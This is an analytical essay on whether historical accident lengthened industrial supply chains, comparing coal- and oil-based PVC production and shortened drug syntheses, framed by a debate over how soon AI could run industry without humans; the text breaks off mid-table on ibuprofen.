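# Whether historical accident explains the form of industry or its amount of complexity

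## The two views and how to count complexity

Almost everything a modern economy makes comes at the end of a long chain of production. A computer chip begins as quartz in a mine, and between the mine and the chip stand refineries, crystal growers, chemical plants, makers of precision machines and the suppliers of all of these. Economic historians have argued for decades over how far chance events decide which technologies such chains contain. Whether those events have also made the chains longer than they need to be is a different question, and it has two rival answers. On the form-only view, history mostly selected among alternatives of roughly equal complexity, so a fresh industrial base would use other materials, reactions and machines, but about as many of them. On the accumulation view, history has added layers and workarounds that a fresh design would not contain, and a redesign could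 be much shorter. (An industrial base is the whole set of processes, machines and materials that it takes to make certain products and to replace the machines that make them.)

The answer matters for forecasts of how soon AI systems could run industry without people. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, described that milestone in *Self-sufficient AI*, a January 2026 post for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. It would be reached when a population of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, robots and factories behind them, could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human died. The systems would have to repair and eventually replace their power supply and buildings just to keep running, and to grow they would have to mine quartz, make wafers, etch chips and build new power stations.

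Later that year, the magazine *Asterisk* published *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*. Cotra thinks AI is more likely than not to become self-sufficient within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, with a median of fifty years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. Much of their disagreement is about robots. Lee doubts that robot hands are anywhere near good enough, or that anyone will soon build robot bodies that run for years without costly repairs. He pointed to sidewalk delivery robots, which worked well six years earlier and still aren't everywhere. Cotra suspects that weak robot brains are a bigger obstacle than weak bodies, and expects general-purpose robotics to spread across physical tasks much as language models spread across writing and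 coding.

The rest of the disagreement is more about the length of the chain. Lee argued that chip factories run on tacit knowledge, the settings and fixes that thousands of specialists carry in their heads. If they all vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the machines. He also argued that a modern civilization has many products with many inputs, scattered over the globe, and that somebody often has to be on site (at a mine in Chile, say) for the 1% of a job that the machine can't do. Cotra replied that companies will train AI on the profitable parts of that knowledge, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest from textbooks and trial and error. Every additional process in the chain helps Lee's case because it adds machines to repair and knowledge to recover. Neither of them asked whether the existing chain could be shorter. The nearest they came was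 Cotra's suggestion that superintelligent systems might skip today's machinery altogether and use small, self-replicating, partly biological devices.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has argued in online debate that a minimal supply chain for semiconductors would be much simpler than the real one, because people have optimized the real one for cost and not for simplicity. His example is slow electron-beam machines for drawing chip patterns. An AI rebuilding industry on its own could put up with equipment that no company would buy. Byrnes is explaining the length of the chain, but he attributes it to cost-cutting rather than historical accident. Firms that sought low costs from the start might still build long chains in a world without historical accidents.

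### How chance picks a technology

A process is path dependent if its outcome depends on the order of earlier events. The Stanford economists W. Brian Arthur and Paul David did the most to bring the idea into economics in the 1980s.

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, began with an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. The drivers don't care which side becomes standard, but each side becomes better to use as more drivers keep to it, so a small early lead grows until everyone drives on the same side. Knowing all the drivers' preferences would not have helped anyone predict which side that would be.

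Arthur then built a more general model with two technologies, A and B, that do the same job. People choose one at a time, each when an old machine wears out, and keep whichever technology gives them the higher payoff at that moment. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Both technologies have increasing returns, because each adoption brings experience and improvements that raise the payoff for later adopters. A person who prefers A gets *a* + *r* × (earlier adopters of A) from technology A and *b* + *r* × (earlier adopters of B) from technology B, where *a* is larger than *b* and *r* is the gain from each earlier adoption.

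The economic historian Douglas Puffert gives a numerical version in a survey of the subject. Each person's favorite technology starts at 10 points and the other at 8, and every ten adoptions add one point. Here, every adoption adds a point, so that a run fits into eight arrivals.

| Arrival | Natural taste | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Choice | Lead of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 8 | A | 1 |
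| 2 | B | 9 | 10 | B | 0 |
| 3 | A | 11 | 9 | A | 1 |
| 4 | A | 12 | 9 | A | 2 |
| 5 | A | 13 | 9 | A | 3 |
| 6 | B | 12 | 11 | A | 4 |
| 7 | B | 13 | 11 | A | 5 |
| 8 | B | 14 | 11 | A | 6 |

The sixth person prefers B but takes A, as does everyone afterwards, because people with a taste for B switch once A leads by more than two adoptions. With Puffert's original numbers, the threshold is a lead of more than twenty. If the same eight people choose between the same two technologies in the mirror-image order, with tastes B, A, B, B, B, A, A, A, then B ends up with seven users and A with one. The eight users collect a total of 95 points in either order, so neither outcome is a mistake.

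Arthur treated the lead as a random walk, which moves up or down by one at each coin toss. Increasing returns put an absorbing barrier on either side of the walk, and it eventually hits one. In the small run, the barriers are at a lead of three. The walk takes nine arrivals on average to reach one of them, and by symmetry each technology wins half the time. Once the walk passes a barrier, the market is locked in, meaning that leaving the present technology costs more than any single user gains by leaving. If popularity instead lowers the payoff, as when the good dam sites for hydroelectric power run out, the barriers push the walk back toward the middle, and the market settles near an even split whatever the order of arrival.

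In the model, adopters can also settle on the technology that is worse in the long run. In another of Arthur's examples, which Puffert reproduces, technology A has a payoff of 10 points at first and gains one point with every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains three. Each new adopter compares the current payoffs and chooses A, so nobody adopts B. After ninety adoptions, A's payoff is 19 points, but B's would have been 31 if people had adopted it instead.

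### Three degrees of path dependence

That last example drew the main attack on the theory. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis pointed out that it requires an odd distribution of knowledge. If nobody knows that B will be better, nobody could have avoided the error. If somebody does know, that person can make money from it, for instance by acquiring B, selling it below cost to the first users and charging more later. They sorted path dependence into three degrees to separate strong claims from weak ones. In the first degree, an early choice binds later ones, and the result is as good as any available alternative. In the second degree, the result is worse than some alternative, but people could not have known this when they chose. In the third degree, the result is worse, and people knew then, or know now, a feasible way to do better. Only the third degree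 is a market failure, and Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that anyone has found a real case of it.

They illustrated the degrees with home video recorders, where the VHS format beat Sony's Betamax. If the formats were equally good and luck decided, the case is first-degree. If Betamax later improved in ways that early buyers could not foresee, it is second-degree. If most buyers preferred Betamax from the start, each unaware that the others did too, it is third-degree. They read the history as fitting none of these degrees. The machines were nearly identical, but Sony had chosen a paperback-sized cassette that held one hour of tape, JVC had chosen a bigger one that held two, and buyers wanted the longer recordings. Puffert accepts that this refutes the idea that the worse format won. He adds that manufacturers and distributors also backed VHS because they saw others backing it, so the order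 of events still affected the result.

The dispute over keyboards has gone on for longer. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced the standard layout to Christopher Sholes, who rearranged the keys of an early typewriter so that its typebars would clash less often. By the time later machines had overcome this problem, schools were teaching touch typing on QWERTY. David named three conditions that kept the layout in place: technical interrelatedness (the typist's memory has to match the machine), economies of scale, and investments that are hard to reverse, since retraining a typist costs more than rearranging keys. He concluded that the industry had standardized on "the wrong system", and cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that such experiments were dubious and cited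 studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6% at most, though the ergonomics expert Donald Norman estimates about 10%. Most recently, Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, have argued that QWERTY came from deliberate, creative design rather than accident.

None of these cases has much to do with the amount of complexity. A Dvorak keyboard has as many keys as a QWERTY keyboard, and a word takes as many keystrokes on either. VHS and Betamax machines both used two recording heads and half-inch tape. Puffert's strongest example of waste is the small coal wagons that British railways kept until after the Second World War. One historian estimates that larger wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56%, but coal in a large wagon goes through the same distinct operations of loading, hauling, shunting and unloading.

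These cases call for some caution because they are mostly contests between standards, and standards that compete for the same use tend to be similar in complexity. Railway gauge, another of Puffert's cases, is more informative because accident affected both form and complexity. The usual gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches comes from a mining tramway near Newcastle where the engineer George Stephenson had worked. Stephenson's rivals for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway proposed 5 feet 6 inches. If they had won the contract, much of the world might now run on wider track, which would change the form of the railway without adding or removing an operation. But local accidents also left neighboring regions with different gauges. Where two gauges meet, somebody has to move the freight to other wagons or fit the wagons with other wheels, an operation that a network designed in one piece would not contain.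 Spain still has its own gauge because conversion would cost an estimated $5 billion.

### The arguments for each view

Nobody seems to have set out the form-only view in full, but one can reconstruct it from Liebowitz and Margolis's first-degree path dependence and from Arthur's remark that the past should contain a "fossil record" of discarded technologies that were as good as the winners, or might have been better with equal development. The argument would go roughly as follows. Several technologies would do for most purposes, and increasing returns let small events determine which one wins. But the number of steps each technology needs depends on the job. Ore contains impurities that somebody has to remove, and a bearing needs a certain smoothness whichever machine grinds it. Steps also cost money, so firms that compete on price always have a reason to cut any that do nothing useful.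 The surviving technology therefore has close to the number of steps the job requires, and the alternatives that lost would have needed about as many.

If that is right, two industries that grew up separately under the same requirements should use different processes but have similar numbers of steps. A firm that builds on an empty site, with no old equipment to accommodate, should end up with about as many steps as its established rivals. The weak premise is that the rejected routes are as long as the chosen one. It is easy to show that several routes exist, and it is hardly in doubt that firms dislike costs, but the equal length of the routes needs proof. Cases of independent invention support it only indirectly. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, working on different continents, found the same way of smelting aluminum in 1886. This suggests that the task leaves inventors few options,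 but it counts at least as much against the view that chance picks the form.

The argument for accumulation starts from the premise that engineers seldom replace a whole system. When a design reaches a limit, they add a workaround, a part or step that gets past the limit, and leave the rest alone. Other parts then come to rely on the addition. Removing it later means changing several things at once, often in plants that belong to different firms, and David's three conditions explain why no single firm will start. Adding is therefore easier than removing, so the chain grows. On this view, the firm on the empty site should end up with a much shorter process than its rivals, step counts should fall abruptly whenever somebody starts over, and a good share of existing steps should serve only other steps. The argument is weakest in assuming that removals are rare, because firms do scrap old plants,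 and if they do so often enough the surplus never gets large.

The first degree fits the form-only view well, since history determines which option wins and nobody is worse off for it, but it doesn't prove that view. Liebowitz and Margolis define all three degrees by wealth, and two routes can be equally valuable even if one has fifty cheap steps and the other thirty expensive ones. The stronger degrees don't prove the accumulation view either, since QWERTY could be as bad as David thought without having any extra keys.

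Accumulation also doesn't require anyone to have made a mistake. Keeping an old plant makes sense as long as its running costs stay below the full cost of a new one, even though the plant may have many steps that no one would include today. Liebowitz and Margolis call this first-degree lock-in. Their evidence that markets rarely make avoidable mistakes therefore doesn't refute the accumulation view. An AI system building on an empty site would have no old plant to keep.

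The political scientist Scott Page (2005), in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, separates processes in which the order of past events matters from processes in which only the collection of events matters. He also points out that history can influence what happens at every moment without influencing the long-run outcome. Both points apply to accumulation. If engineers patch whatever technology they have, every path leads to a long chain, and its length depends little on which technology won first. Accident would then explain the form of industry, but the surplus complexity would come from the habit of patching. If firms clear out their processes every few decades, the surplus at any given time is real but temporary.

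### What to count

Testing these views requires a definition of "long". The step count of a product is the number of distinct operations between stated starting materials and a stated product. Other ways of counting can give different results. Four hundred identical bolts in an engine are four hundred parts, but only one kind of part and perhaps one supplier. Step counts also depend on convention, since a chemist may count a reaction and the two washes that follow it as one step or three. Using the same convention on both sides of a comparison matters more than which convention is chosen.

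A fair comparison also has to hold fixed the product, its performance, the scale of production and the starting materials. A candle takes fewer steps to make than an electric lamp, but that is not evidence that historical accident made lamps complex. Making a few grams of a drug by hand in a flask may require none of the equipment needed to make a thousand tons. Starting materials are the easiest to overlook. Byrnes has described an AI that survives at first on solar panels and chips scavenged from empty houses and data centers. Its supply chain is very short because it starts with finished products, but when those run out it would need the full supply chain to make more.

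Another case is moved complexity, in which steps removed from one process reappear in the machines, catalysts or purchased inputs it uses. Suppose a chemist replaces five reactions with one that relies on a special catalyst. The product's step count falls by four, but if the catalyst takes eight steps to make, the industrial base as a whole grows by four. If twenty products use the same catalyst and each saves four steps, the base loses eighty steps and gains eight. A shared process counts only once in the base, so removing a step from one product saves nothing overall if another product still depends on it. The count for the whole base is the one that matters in the debate between Cotra and Lee, because machines that run without people have to supply everything, including each other's spare parts. For most real products, only the count for a single process is available, so one has to ask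 each time where the missing steps went.

### Three ratios

Suppose, then, that somebody has counted properly and found that a product takes far more steps than it has to. Several causes could lie behind the gap, and four lengths are enough to separate them. One is the observed length, the number of steps that factories use now. Another is the length of the cheapest route that one would choose today, starting from scratch with known methods. The simplest known route is the shortest that anyone knows how to run, whatever it costs. The simplest possible route is the shortest that physics and chemistry allow, whether or not anyone has discovered it. Dividing each length by the next gives three ratios:

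- history ratio = observed length / cheapest known route
- aim ratio = cheapest known route / simplest known route
- knowledge ratio = simplest known route / simplest possible route

Multiply them and the middle terms cancel, which leaves an identity:

observed length / shortest possible length = history ratio × aim ratio × knowledge ratio

In a hypothetical example, factories make a valve in 60 steps. An engineer with an empty site and today's methods would choose a 50-step route because it is the cheapest. The shortest known route has 30 steps, but it wastes material and runs slowly. The shortest possible route has 20 steps, and nobody has found it. The history ratio is 60/50, or 1.2, the aim ratio is 50/30, or about 1.67, and the knowledge ratio is 30/20, or 1.5. Their product is 3, so the actual route is three times as long as the shortest possible one. Of the 40 surplus steps, history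 accounts for 10, the pursuit of low cost for 20, and ignorance for 10.

A superintelligence could try to eliminate all forty extra steps. It could drop ten merely by starting over, another twenty by accepting a more expensive process, and the last ten by discovering something new. A forecaster who only wants to know how short the chain could get may not care how the steps are removed, but this matters for judging whether historical accident made industry complicated, because history accounts for only a small part of the threefold surplus in this example. A working 30-step process would prove that the valve takes twice as many steps as it needs to, but not that history lengthened the chain.

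The two views imply different values for the history ratio. If history affects only the form of industry, the ratio should be close to 1, and it may even be below 1, since today's cheapest route can be longer than the old one. If layers have accumulated, the ratio should be well above 1. The other two ratios are always at least 1, because the simplest known route cannot be longer than the cheapest known route, and the simplest possible route cannot be longer than the simplest known one. Byrnes's remark about cost and simplicity is a claim that the aim ratio is large, which is compatible with either view of history.

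How much of the aim ratio an AI would want to exploit depends on its situation. A later post in Planned Obsolescence distinguishes the point at which machines could barely keep up production without people, which Cotra calls adequacy, from supremacy, the point at which production would rise if people left. A system struggling to reach adequacy has good reason to prefer a wasteful thirty-step process that it can manage to an efficient fifty-step process that it can't. Once it has a working industry and wants to grow quickly, efficiency matters more, and it may add back some of the steps.

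The ratios are not completely separate, because history also influences what people discover. Arthur gives the example of the steam car. Gasoline engines took a small lead in North America in the late 1890s, larger manufacturers switched to them, and the engineering effort followed. Arthur cites later studies suggesting that steam might have been preferable with the same development. Puffert reports that the economist Robin Cowan has made a similar argument about nuclear power: the light-water reactor came out of submarine programs, was rushed into civilian use during the Cold War, and then kept its lead because engineers gained experience with it that they never gained with rival designs. In such cases, history shapes which methods are known. It also shapes today's prices, since a material may be cheap only because an existing industry already produces it in bulk.

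Suppose that, with the same effort spent on a neglected technology, engineers would now know a 40-step way of making the valve that costs less than the 50-step route. The history ratio as defined above would still be 1.2, because nobody actually knows the 40-step route. The ten steps it would have saved are counted in the aim ratio instead, as if low cost required them, which makes that ratio 50/30 rather than 40/30. The knowledge ratio is 30/20 either way. On a wider reading, history is responsible for a ratio of 60/40, or 1.5. Only the narrower figure can be measured. The wider one depends on a guess about research that nobody did, and chance may just as well have led engineers to an unusually short route.

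## PVC made from coal and PVC made from oil and gas

PVC (polyvinyl chloride) is the plastic in water pipes, window frames and cable insulation. Factories make it by linking molecules of a gas, vinyl chloride, which they produce in two different ways. Most Chinese plants make the gas from acetylene, which comes from coal and limestone, while nearly all other plants make it from ethylene, which comes from oil or natural gas. Both industries are huge and have had decades to remove useless steps. If the form-only view is right, they should need about the same number of steps.

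At the end of 2025, China could make about 29.9 million tons of PVC a year, 28% of it from ethylene, according to the market-data site SunSirs' *China PVC Market Declined in 2025 Due to Capacity Expansion* (2026). That leaves about 21.5 million tons for the coal route. Ethylene accounts for two-thirds of vinyl chloride production worldwide, according to *Cationic Gold on Heteroatom Doped Carbon Supports for Vinyl Chloride Production* (2026), so coal accounts for roughly a third, almost all of it in China. In evidence to the international treaty on mercury pollution, the United States counted only two acetylene plants outside China, one in India and one in Uzbekistan (Minamata Convention on Mercury, *Information on the economic and technical feasibility of mercury-free catalyst*, 2025).

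### The coal route

A kiln heats limestone until it gives off carbon dioxide and leaves lime. Ovens bake coal without air until little but carbon remains, which is coke. An electric furnace then heats lime and coke together to around 2,000°C, and they form calcium carbide, a gray solid:

CaO + 3C → CaC₂ + CO

Carbide reacts with water at once and gives off acetylene, leaving a slag of slaked lime:

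CaC₂ + 2H₂O → C₂H₂ + Ca(OH)₂

The plant washes sulfur and phosphorus compounds out of the acetylene and dries it. Meanwhile, a burner combines hydrogen and chlorine into hydrogen chloride. The two gases then meet over a catalyst, mercuric chloride on activated carbon, at 130 to 180°C, the range that *Acetylene in Organic Synthesis* (2018) gives:

C₂H₂ + HCl → C₂H₃Cl

Acetylene takes up the whole hydrogen chloride molecule, so this reaction has no by-product and only purification remains. Most of the material is handled in the earlier stages. One large plant in Shaanxi province uses 900,000 tons of carbide a year to make 600,000 tons of PVC.

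### The oil route

A refinery distills crude oil and sends a light fraction, naphtha, to a steam cracker. (American plants mostly crack ethane from natural gas instead.) The cracker heats the naphtha with steam to more than 800°C for less than a second, which breaks it into a mixture of smaller molecules. The plant then compresses, washes, dries and chills the mixture to distill out the ethylene.

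Ethylene has two more hydrogen atoms than acetylene, so adding hydrogen chloride to it would produce a different compound, ethyl chloride. The plant has to put chlorine in and take hydrogen out. It does so through an intermediate called dichloroethane. Brazil's submission to the Minamata Convention gives the conditions, and Plastics Europe's *Vinyl chloride (VCM) and Polyvinyl chloride (PVC)* (2022) gives the reactions. Ethylene first takes up chlorine, typically at 50 to 70°C:

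C₂H₄ + Cl₂ → C₂H₄Cl₂

A furnace at 470 to 540°C then splits the dichloroethane:

C₂H₄Cl₂ → C₂H₃Cl + HCl

Only 60 to 70% of it reacts in one pass, and the plant sends the rest around again. Half of the chlorine comes out as hydrogen chloride. Another reactor puts this to use at 250 to 350°C over copper chloride, by combining it with oxygen and fresh ethylene:

C₂H₄ + 2HCl + ½O₂ → C₂H₄Cl₂ + H₂O

This is oxychlorination. In a "balanced" plant, it makes half of the dichloroethane and consumes all of the hydrogen chloride from the furnace.

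### Counting the steps

In the table, each main reaction counts as one operation. All the washing, drying and distilling between two main reactions, together with any reaction that only destroys impurities, also counts as one. Both columns start with raw materials at the factory gate and end with pure vinyl chloride. Chlorine, hydrogen, power and catalysts come from outside.

| | Coal route | Oil route |
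|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heat limestone to make lime | Distill crude oil to get naphtha |
| 2 | Bake coal to make coke | Crack the naphtha with steam |
| 3 | Fuse lime and coke into carbide | Separate out the ethylene |
| 4 | React carbide with water to make acetylene | Add chlorine to ethylene |
| 5 | Clean and dry the acetylene | Oxychlorinate ethylene with recycled hydrogen chloride |
| 6 | Burn hydrogen in chlorine | Purify the dichloroethane |
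| 7 | Add hydrogen chloride to acetylene | Split the dichloroethane |
| 8 | Purify the vinyl chloride | Separate the vinyl chloride and recycle the rest |

The exact tie is partly luck. Counting only reactions gives six for coal and four for oil, because more of the oil route's steps are separations. Listing every wash, compressor, dryer and distillation column would give roughly eighteen operations for coal and twenty for oil in plants of a typical layout, with nine of the twenty in the cracker's separation section. Tao's *Life Cycle Analysis of Calcium Carbide Method Polyvinyl Chloride* divides the coal route into only four units, one of which is the final conversion to PVC. None of these ways of counting makes either route twice as long as the other.

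The boundary matters more than the convention:

| What the count includes | Coal route | Oil route |
|---|---|---|
| From clean acetylene or ethylene onward | 3 | 5 |
| From limestone and coal, or from crude oil | 8 | 8 |
| The same, plus chlorine and electric power | 13 | 13 |
| The same, plus the main catalysts, made from ore | 19 | 22 |

The coal route has a simpler vinyl chloride plant than the oil route. But upstream it needs a lime kiln, coke oven and carbide furnace, which have no counterpart in the oil route and offset that advantage.

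Producing chlorine and power adds the same five operations to both columns: purifying brine, splitting it with electricity, drying the chlorine, raising steam and turning a generator. Both routes also need the same amount of chlorine, because each molecule of vinyl chloride contains one chlorine atom. Vallette (2019), in *Chlorine and Building Materials*, estimates 0.61 kilograms per kilogram of PVC, including losses. The coal route also needs hydrogen, but splitting brine releases one molecule of hydrogen with every molecule of chlorine, which is the ratio the burner requires.

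The catalysts add six operations to the coal route: roasting mercury ore, turning the metal into mercuric chloride, charring the carbon, activating it, soaking it in the mercury salt and recovering the mercury afterwards. They add nine to the oil route: about four to get copper from ore, three to make the alumina that carries it, one to make the copper chloride and one to soak the alumina in it. These counts are rough, and an operation for a few grams of catalyst counts as much as one for a ton of carbide.

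The number of operations each route needs also depends on what else the economy makes. Copper and alumina have many other uses, while vinyl chloride production is the largest remaining industrial use of mercury, according to the Zero Mercury Working Group's *ZMWG COP6 Statement on VCM* (2025), and mercury mines supply much of that mercury. Refineries, crackers, lime kilns and coke ovens also serve other products. An industrial base that already had all of these would need about ten additional operations for the coal route (four of them for mercury) and seven for the oil route. A base with steelworks but no oil industry would need fewer additional operations for the coal route.

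The ratio of coal steps to oil steps ranges from 0.6 to about 1.4, depending on the boundary, and is about 1 when both counts start from raw materials. This roughly agrees with the form-only view. The comparison could have revealed a threefold difference, but it can't show whether one route is 20% longer.

### Energy, slag and mercury

Routes of equal length can differ greatly in energy use and emissions. Plastics Europe estimates that European plants use an average of 47.6 megajoules of non-renewable energy and emit 1.64 kilograms of CO₂-equivalent per kilogram of vinyl chloride, counting from the oil well onward. The energy figure includes the fuel value of the oil that ends up in the product, and burning a kilogram of vinyl chloride would release 17.5 megajoules.

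The carbide furnace is the main user of energy in the coal route. Standard heats of formation show that the furnace reaction absorbs at least 7.4 megajoules per kilogram of vinyl chloride, all of which must be supplied as electricity. A coal-fired power station with 40% efficiency burns more than 18 megajoules of coal to supply this, even if the furnace loses no heat. Huo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Life cycle assessment and sustainable production evaluation of calcium carbide industry*, found that coal-fired electricity affected the environmental burden of Chinese carbide more than any other input.

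*Influence of Hydrogen and Oxygen Impurities on Platinum-Catalyzed Acetylene Hydrochlorination* (2025) also reports that making a kilogram of acetylene from carbide produces 3.6 kilograms of CO₂ and 2.8 kilograms of lime slag. That works out to about 1.5 kilograms of CO₂ and 1.2 kilograms of slag per kilogram of vinyl chloride. The limestone and coke account for about 3.4 of the 3.6 kilograms of CO₂, so the figure can include very little from electricity, and the true total must be a good deal higher. INEOS, a European PVC producer, said in September 2026 that Chinese production can have more than four times the carbon footprint of European production. INEOS was supporting an anti-dumping case against Chinese PVC at the time, but the Chinese footprint is clearly higher.

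Mercury also evaporates slowly from the catalyst. China told the Minamata Convention that its industry has used no more than 49 grams per ton of product since 2020. *Cationic Gold* puts emissions at up to 600 grams per ton, which can't be typical. The Zero Mercury Working Group reports that the Chinese industry consumed 670 to 790 tons of mercury a year in 2019 and 2020. At 600 grams per ton, that would be enough to make little more than a million tons of vinyl chloride, a small fraction of what China makes.

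Since August 2017, China has prohibited mercury in new vinyl chloride processes. The leading replacement is gold, of which a plant needs about a third of a gram per ton of product. Three Chinese companies use gold catalysts on lines with a combined capacity of 1.1 million tons a year. But gold requires drier gas and a hotter reactor than the older plants were designed for, and China estimates that new reactors and drying equipment for the whole industry would cost more than 10 billion yuan. Switzerland told the parties to the Minamata Convention on Mercury that mercury-free production is already feasible and competitive, while China called its feasibility uncertain. Under the treaty, this use of mercury has to end five years after the parties agree that the alternatives work. The convention's *Decision MC-6/5* (2025) records that they had not reached agreement and postpones the question to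 their next meeting.

The catalyst is a small but clear case of history determining the form. Old plants use mercury and new ones use gold, mostly because of when they were built, and both kinds have eight operations by the count above. On a finer count, gold adds a drying stage, which in a refitted plant is a workaround.

### Cheap coal or historical accident?

The choice between coal and oil mostly doesn't look like an accident of history, though the form-only view also requires it to be one.

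Producers everywhere first made vinyl chloride from acetylene. American companies began doing so in the 1920s and started to switch to ethylene in the 1950s, and ethylene was the main raw material by the 1980s. According to Plastics Europe, the same change happened in Europe because acetylene was expensive and big new steam crackers had made ethylene abundant. Acetylene's initial hold on the whole market would be permanent in Arthur's model, but acetylene lost it within a few decades, once the price of ethylene fell.

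China then moved toward coal. Its PVC capacity grew from 15.2 million tons in 2007 to 24.8 million in 2013, according to figures from the broker Northeast Securities in 金融界's *东北证券：PVC行业价格及利润处于历史低位水平* (2026). In 2019, Vallette found that 83% of Chinese capacity used acetylene. The companies that built new coal plants had cheap coal and little oil, and the ethylene process had been mature for decades by then, so they weren't bound by an earlier choice.

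The locations of China's PVC plants fit this explanation. Companies in the same country, at about the same time, chose different routes according to what was nearby. Vallette reports that three of the world's four largest PVC plants are in the Chinese interior, and all three use acetylene. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, told the Minamata Convention that almost half of the vinyl chloride capacity China added in 2024 used ethylene, mostly in the east, where ethylene is easier to get.

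Geology is only part of the explanation, since South Korea has hardly any oil and still makes vinyl chloride from ethylene. A country without oil can rely on imports, but China has political reasons not to. *Global Impacts of China's Chemicals Buildout* (Rhodium Group, November 2026) describes a drive for self-sufficiency in chemicals, which the Iran war has probably strengthened. The war showed the risk of relying on imports when it closed the Strait of Hormuz and India's imports of dichloroethane from the Middle East fell sharply (Argus Media, *Middle East EDC flows to India fall sharply in 1H 2026*, 2026). A government with a history of worrying about its oil supply may keep coal plants that prices alone would not justify.

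Some of today's coal capacity may also survive only because it is already built. According to the Northeast Securities figures, all the PVC capacity China has closed since 2020 was carbide capacity. The acetylene share has fallen from Vallette's 83% to about 72%, though the two figures come from different surveys, so the size of the drop is uncertain. If the share keeps falling as old plants close, that would support this explanation.

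A region's resource endowment is what it has in the ground or can buy cheaply. A historical accident, here, is an event that could easily have gone otherwise and that still determines the technology after its original cause has gone. A change in the endowment can distinguish the two. American and European producers switched from acetylene when ethylene became cheap, which suggests that endowment determined their choice of technology. If they had kept using acetylene for another fifty years out of habit, that would have been path dependence.

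A choice driven by resources is weaker evidence about the role of historical accident. Prices largely determined the technology, which left little room for accident, and the two industries started from different materials, so they weren't solving the same problem. Both counts came to eight, which shows that getting from coal to vinyl chloride takes about as many steps as getting there from crude oil. It doesn't show that the routes a coal-rich country rejected were as long as the one it took.

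A rough check is possible because China also turns coal into ethylene, by way of methanol, and a PVC plant can use that ethylene. Plants on this route separate oxygen from air, gasify the coal, adjust the gas with steam, clean it, make methanol, purify it, convert it to a mixture containing ethylene, and separate that mixture. The five operations from ethylene to vinyl chloride bring the total to thirteen, compared with eight for another known route from the same coal. The form-only view needs to be tested on comparisons like this one, and it does noticeably worse here, because the number of steps varies even when the raw material and the product are the same.

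### What a new plant would leave out

None of this means that the existing plants have surplus steps. Companies have recently built on empty sites, so one can estimate the history ratio by comparing their new plants with the old ones. The Shaanxi plant with the 900,000 tons of carbide opened in April 2024. It has very large production lines, a gold catalyst and automatic slag removal, but it still makes acetylene from carbide and adds hydrogen chloride to it. New ethylene plants still go through dichloroethane. On this evidence, the history ratio is close to 1 for both routes. The builders had little reason to try anything radical, because they were buying proven technology in an economy that already sold carbide and ethylene. This doesn't affect the estimate, because the ratio covers only known methods.

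A designer starting with an empty site couldn't simply remove oxychlorination, which looks like the least necessary step in either chain because it exists only to deal with the hydrogen chloride from another step. Without it, half of the chlorine would leave the plant as hydrogen chloride, which somebody would have to buy or dispose of.

One Chinese company, Dezhou Shihua Chemical, has found a way around this. It reacts acetylene directly with dichloroethane over a barium catalyst, in a process with an expected capacity of 200,000 tons a year:

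C₂H₂ + C₂H₄Cl₂ → 2C₂H₃Cl

This process needs no mercury, oxychlorination, dichloroethane furnace or hydrogen chloride burner. It takes four operations starting from clean acetylene and ethylene, but twelve starting from raw materials, because the plant depends on both a carbide furnace and a steam cracker to supply the two gases. The process therefore moves complexity upstream, to making those gases.

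Replacing the cracker with a fermentation plant doesn't help either. Making ethylene from crude oil takes three operations, while making it from sugar takes five: extracting the sugar, fermenting it, distilling the ethanol, removing water from the ethanol molecules to form ethylene, and purifying the ethylene. George Mason University's *Appendix 7 Technologies Under Development* (2022) reports that it takes almost 1.7 tons of ethanol to make a ton of ethylene, and that the process emits more than three times as much CO₂ as the crackers it would replace.

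Where natural gas is available, PVC can be made in fewer steps. Burning methane with too little oxygen, or passing it through an electric plasma, produces acetylene without lime, coke, carbide or slag. Cleaning the gas, making the acetylene, separating it and completing the last three steps of the coal route takes six operations with plasma, or seven if the plant has to separate oxygen from air. The usual route from natural gas, through ethane and ethylene, takes eight. If ethylene is the cheapest choice at such a site, its aim ratio is at least 8/6, or about 1.3. A builder willing to pay more for electricity could use known methods to eliminate two of the eight steps.

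## Drug manufacturing routes that became shorter

New PVC plants keep nearly all the steps of the old ones, but some drugs now take half as many steps as before, or fewer. Drugs are also a cleaner test than plastics, because every route to a drug must produce the same exact molecule, and chemists routinely publish the number of steps. If old workarounds have lengthened industrial processes, the discarded drug routes should contain many of them.

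### What chemists count as a step

A step usually means one reaction plus any washing, filtering or distilling needed to get a usable product. Chemists often count several reactions as one step if they run them in the same vessel without isolating anything in between. When a route has branches, chemists may count only the steps along the longest branch. If two halves of a molecule take five steps each and one more step joins them, the "longest linear sequence" is six steps, although the whole route takes eleven.

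A shorter route can save more steps when the count includes making the starting materials. According to *Industrially Relevant Enzyme Cascades for Drug Synthesis and Their Ecological Assessment* (Siedentop and Rosenthal, 2022), the original route to molnupiravir, Merck's pill against COVID-19, takes five steps from uridine, with a yield below 10%. Making uridine from ribose (a sugar) and uracil takes another five. Merck later found a three-step route that begins with ribose and has a yield of 69%. The new route therefore cuts the count from five steps to three for a chemist who buys uridine, and from ten to three for an economy that has to make it. The larger saving is the relevant one for an industrial base, though it doesn't account for the six enzymes that the new route needs.

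### Ibuprofen in six steps and in three

The British company Boots discovered ibuprofen in the 1960s and made it in six steps. In 1992, BHC, a joint venture between Boots and the chemical company Hoechst Celanese, opened a plant in Texas that makes it in three steps. Both routes start with isobutylbenzene, which already contains ten of ibuprofen's thirteen carbon atoms. Both then attach the other three and turn the last one into an acid group.

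| Step | Boots route | BHC route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attach two carbons, giving a ketone | Attach two carbons, giving the same ketone |
| 2 | Attach two more carbons | Add hydrogen, giving an alcohol |
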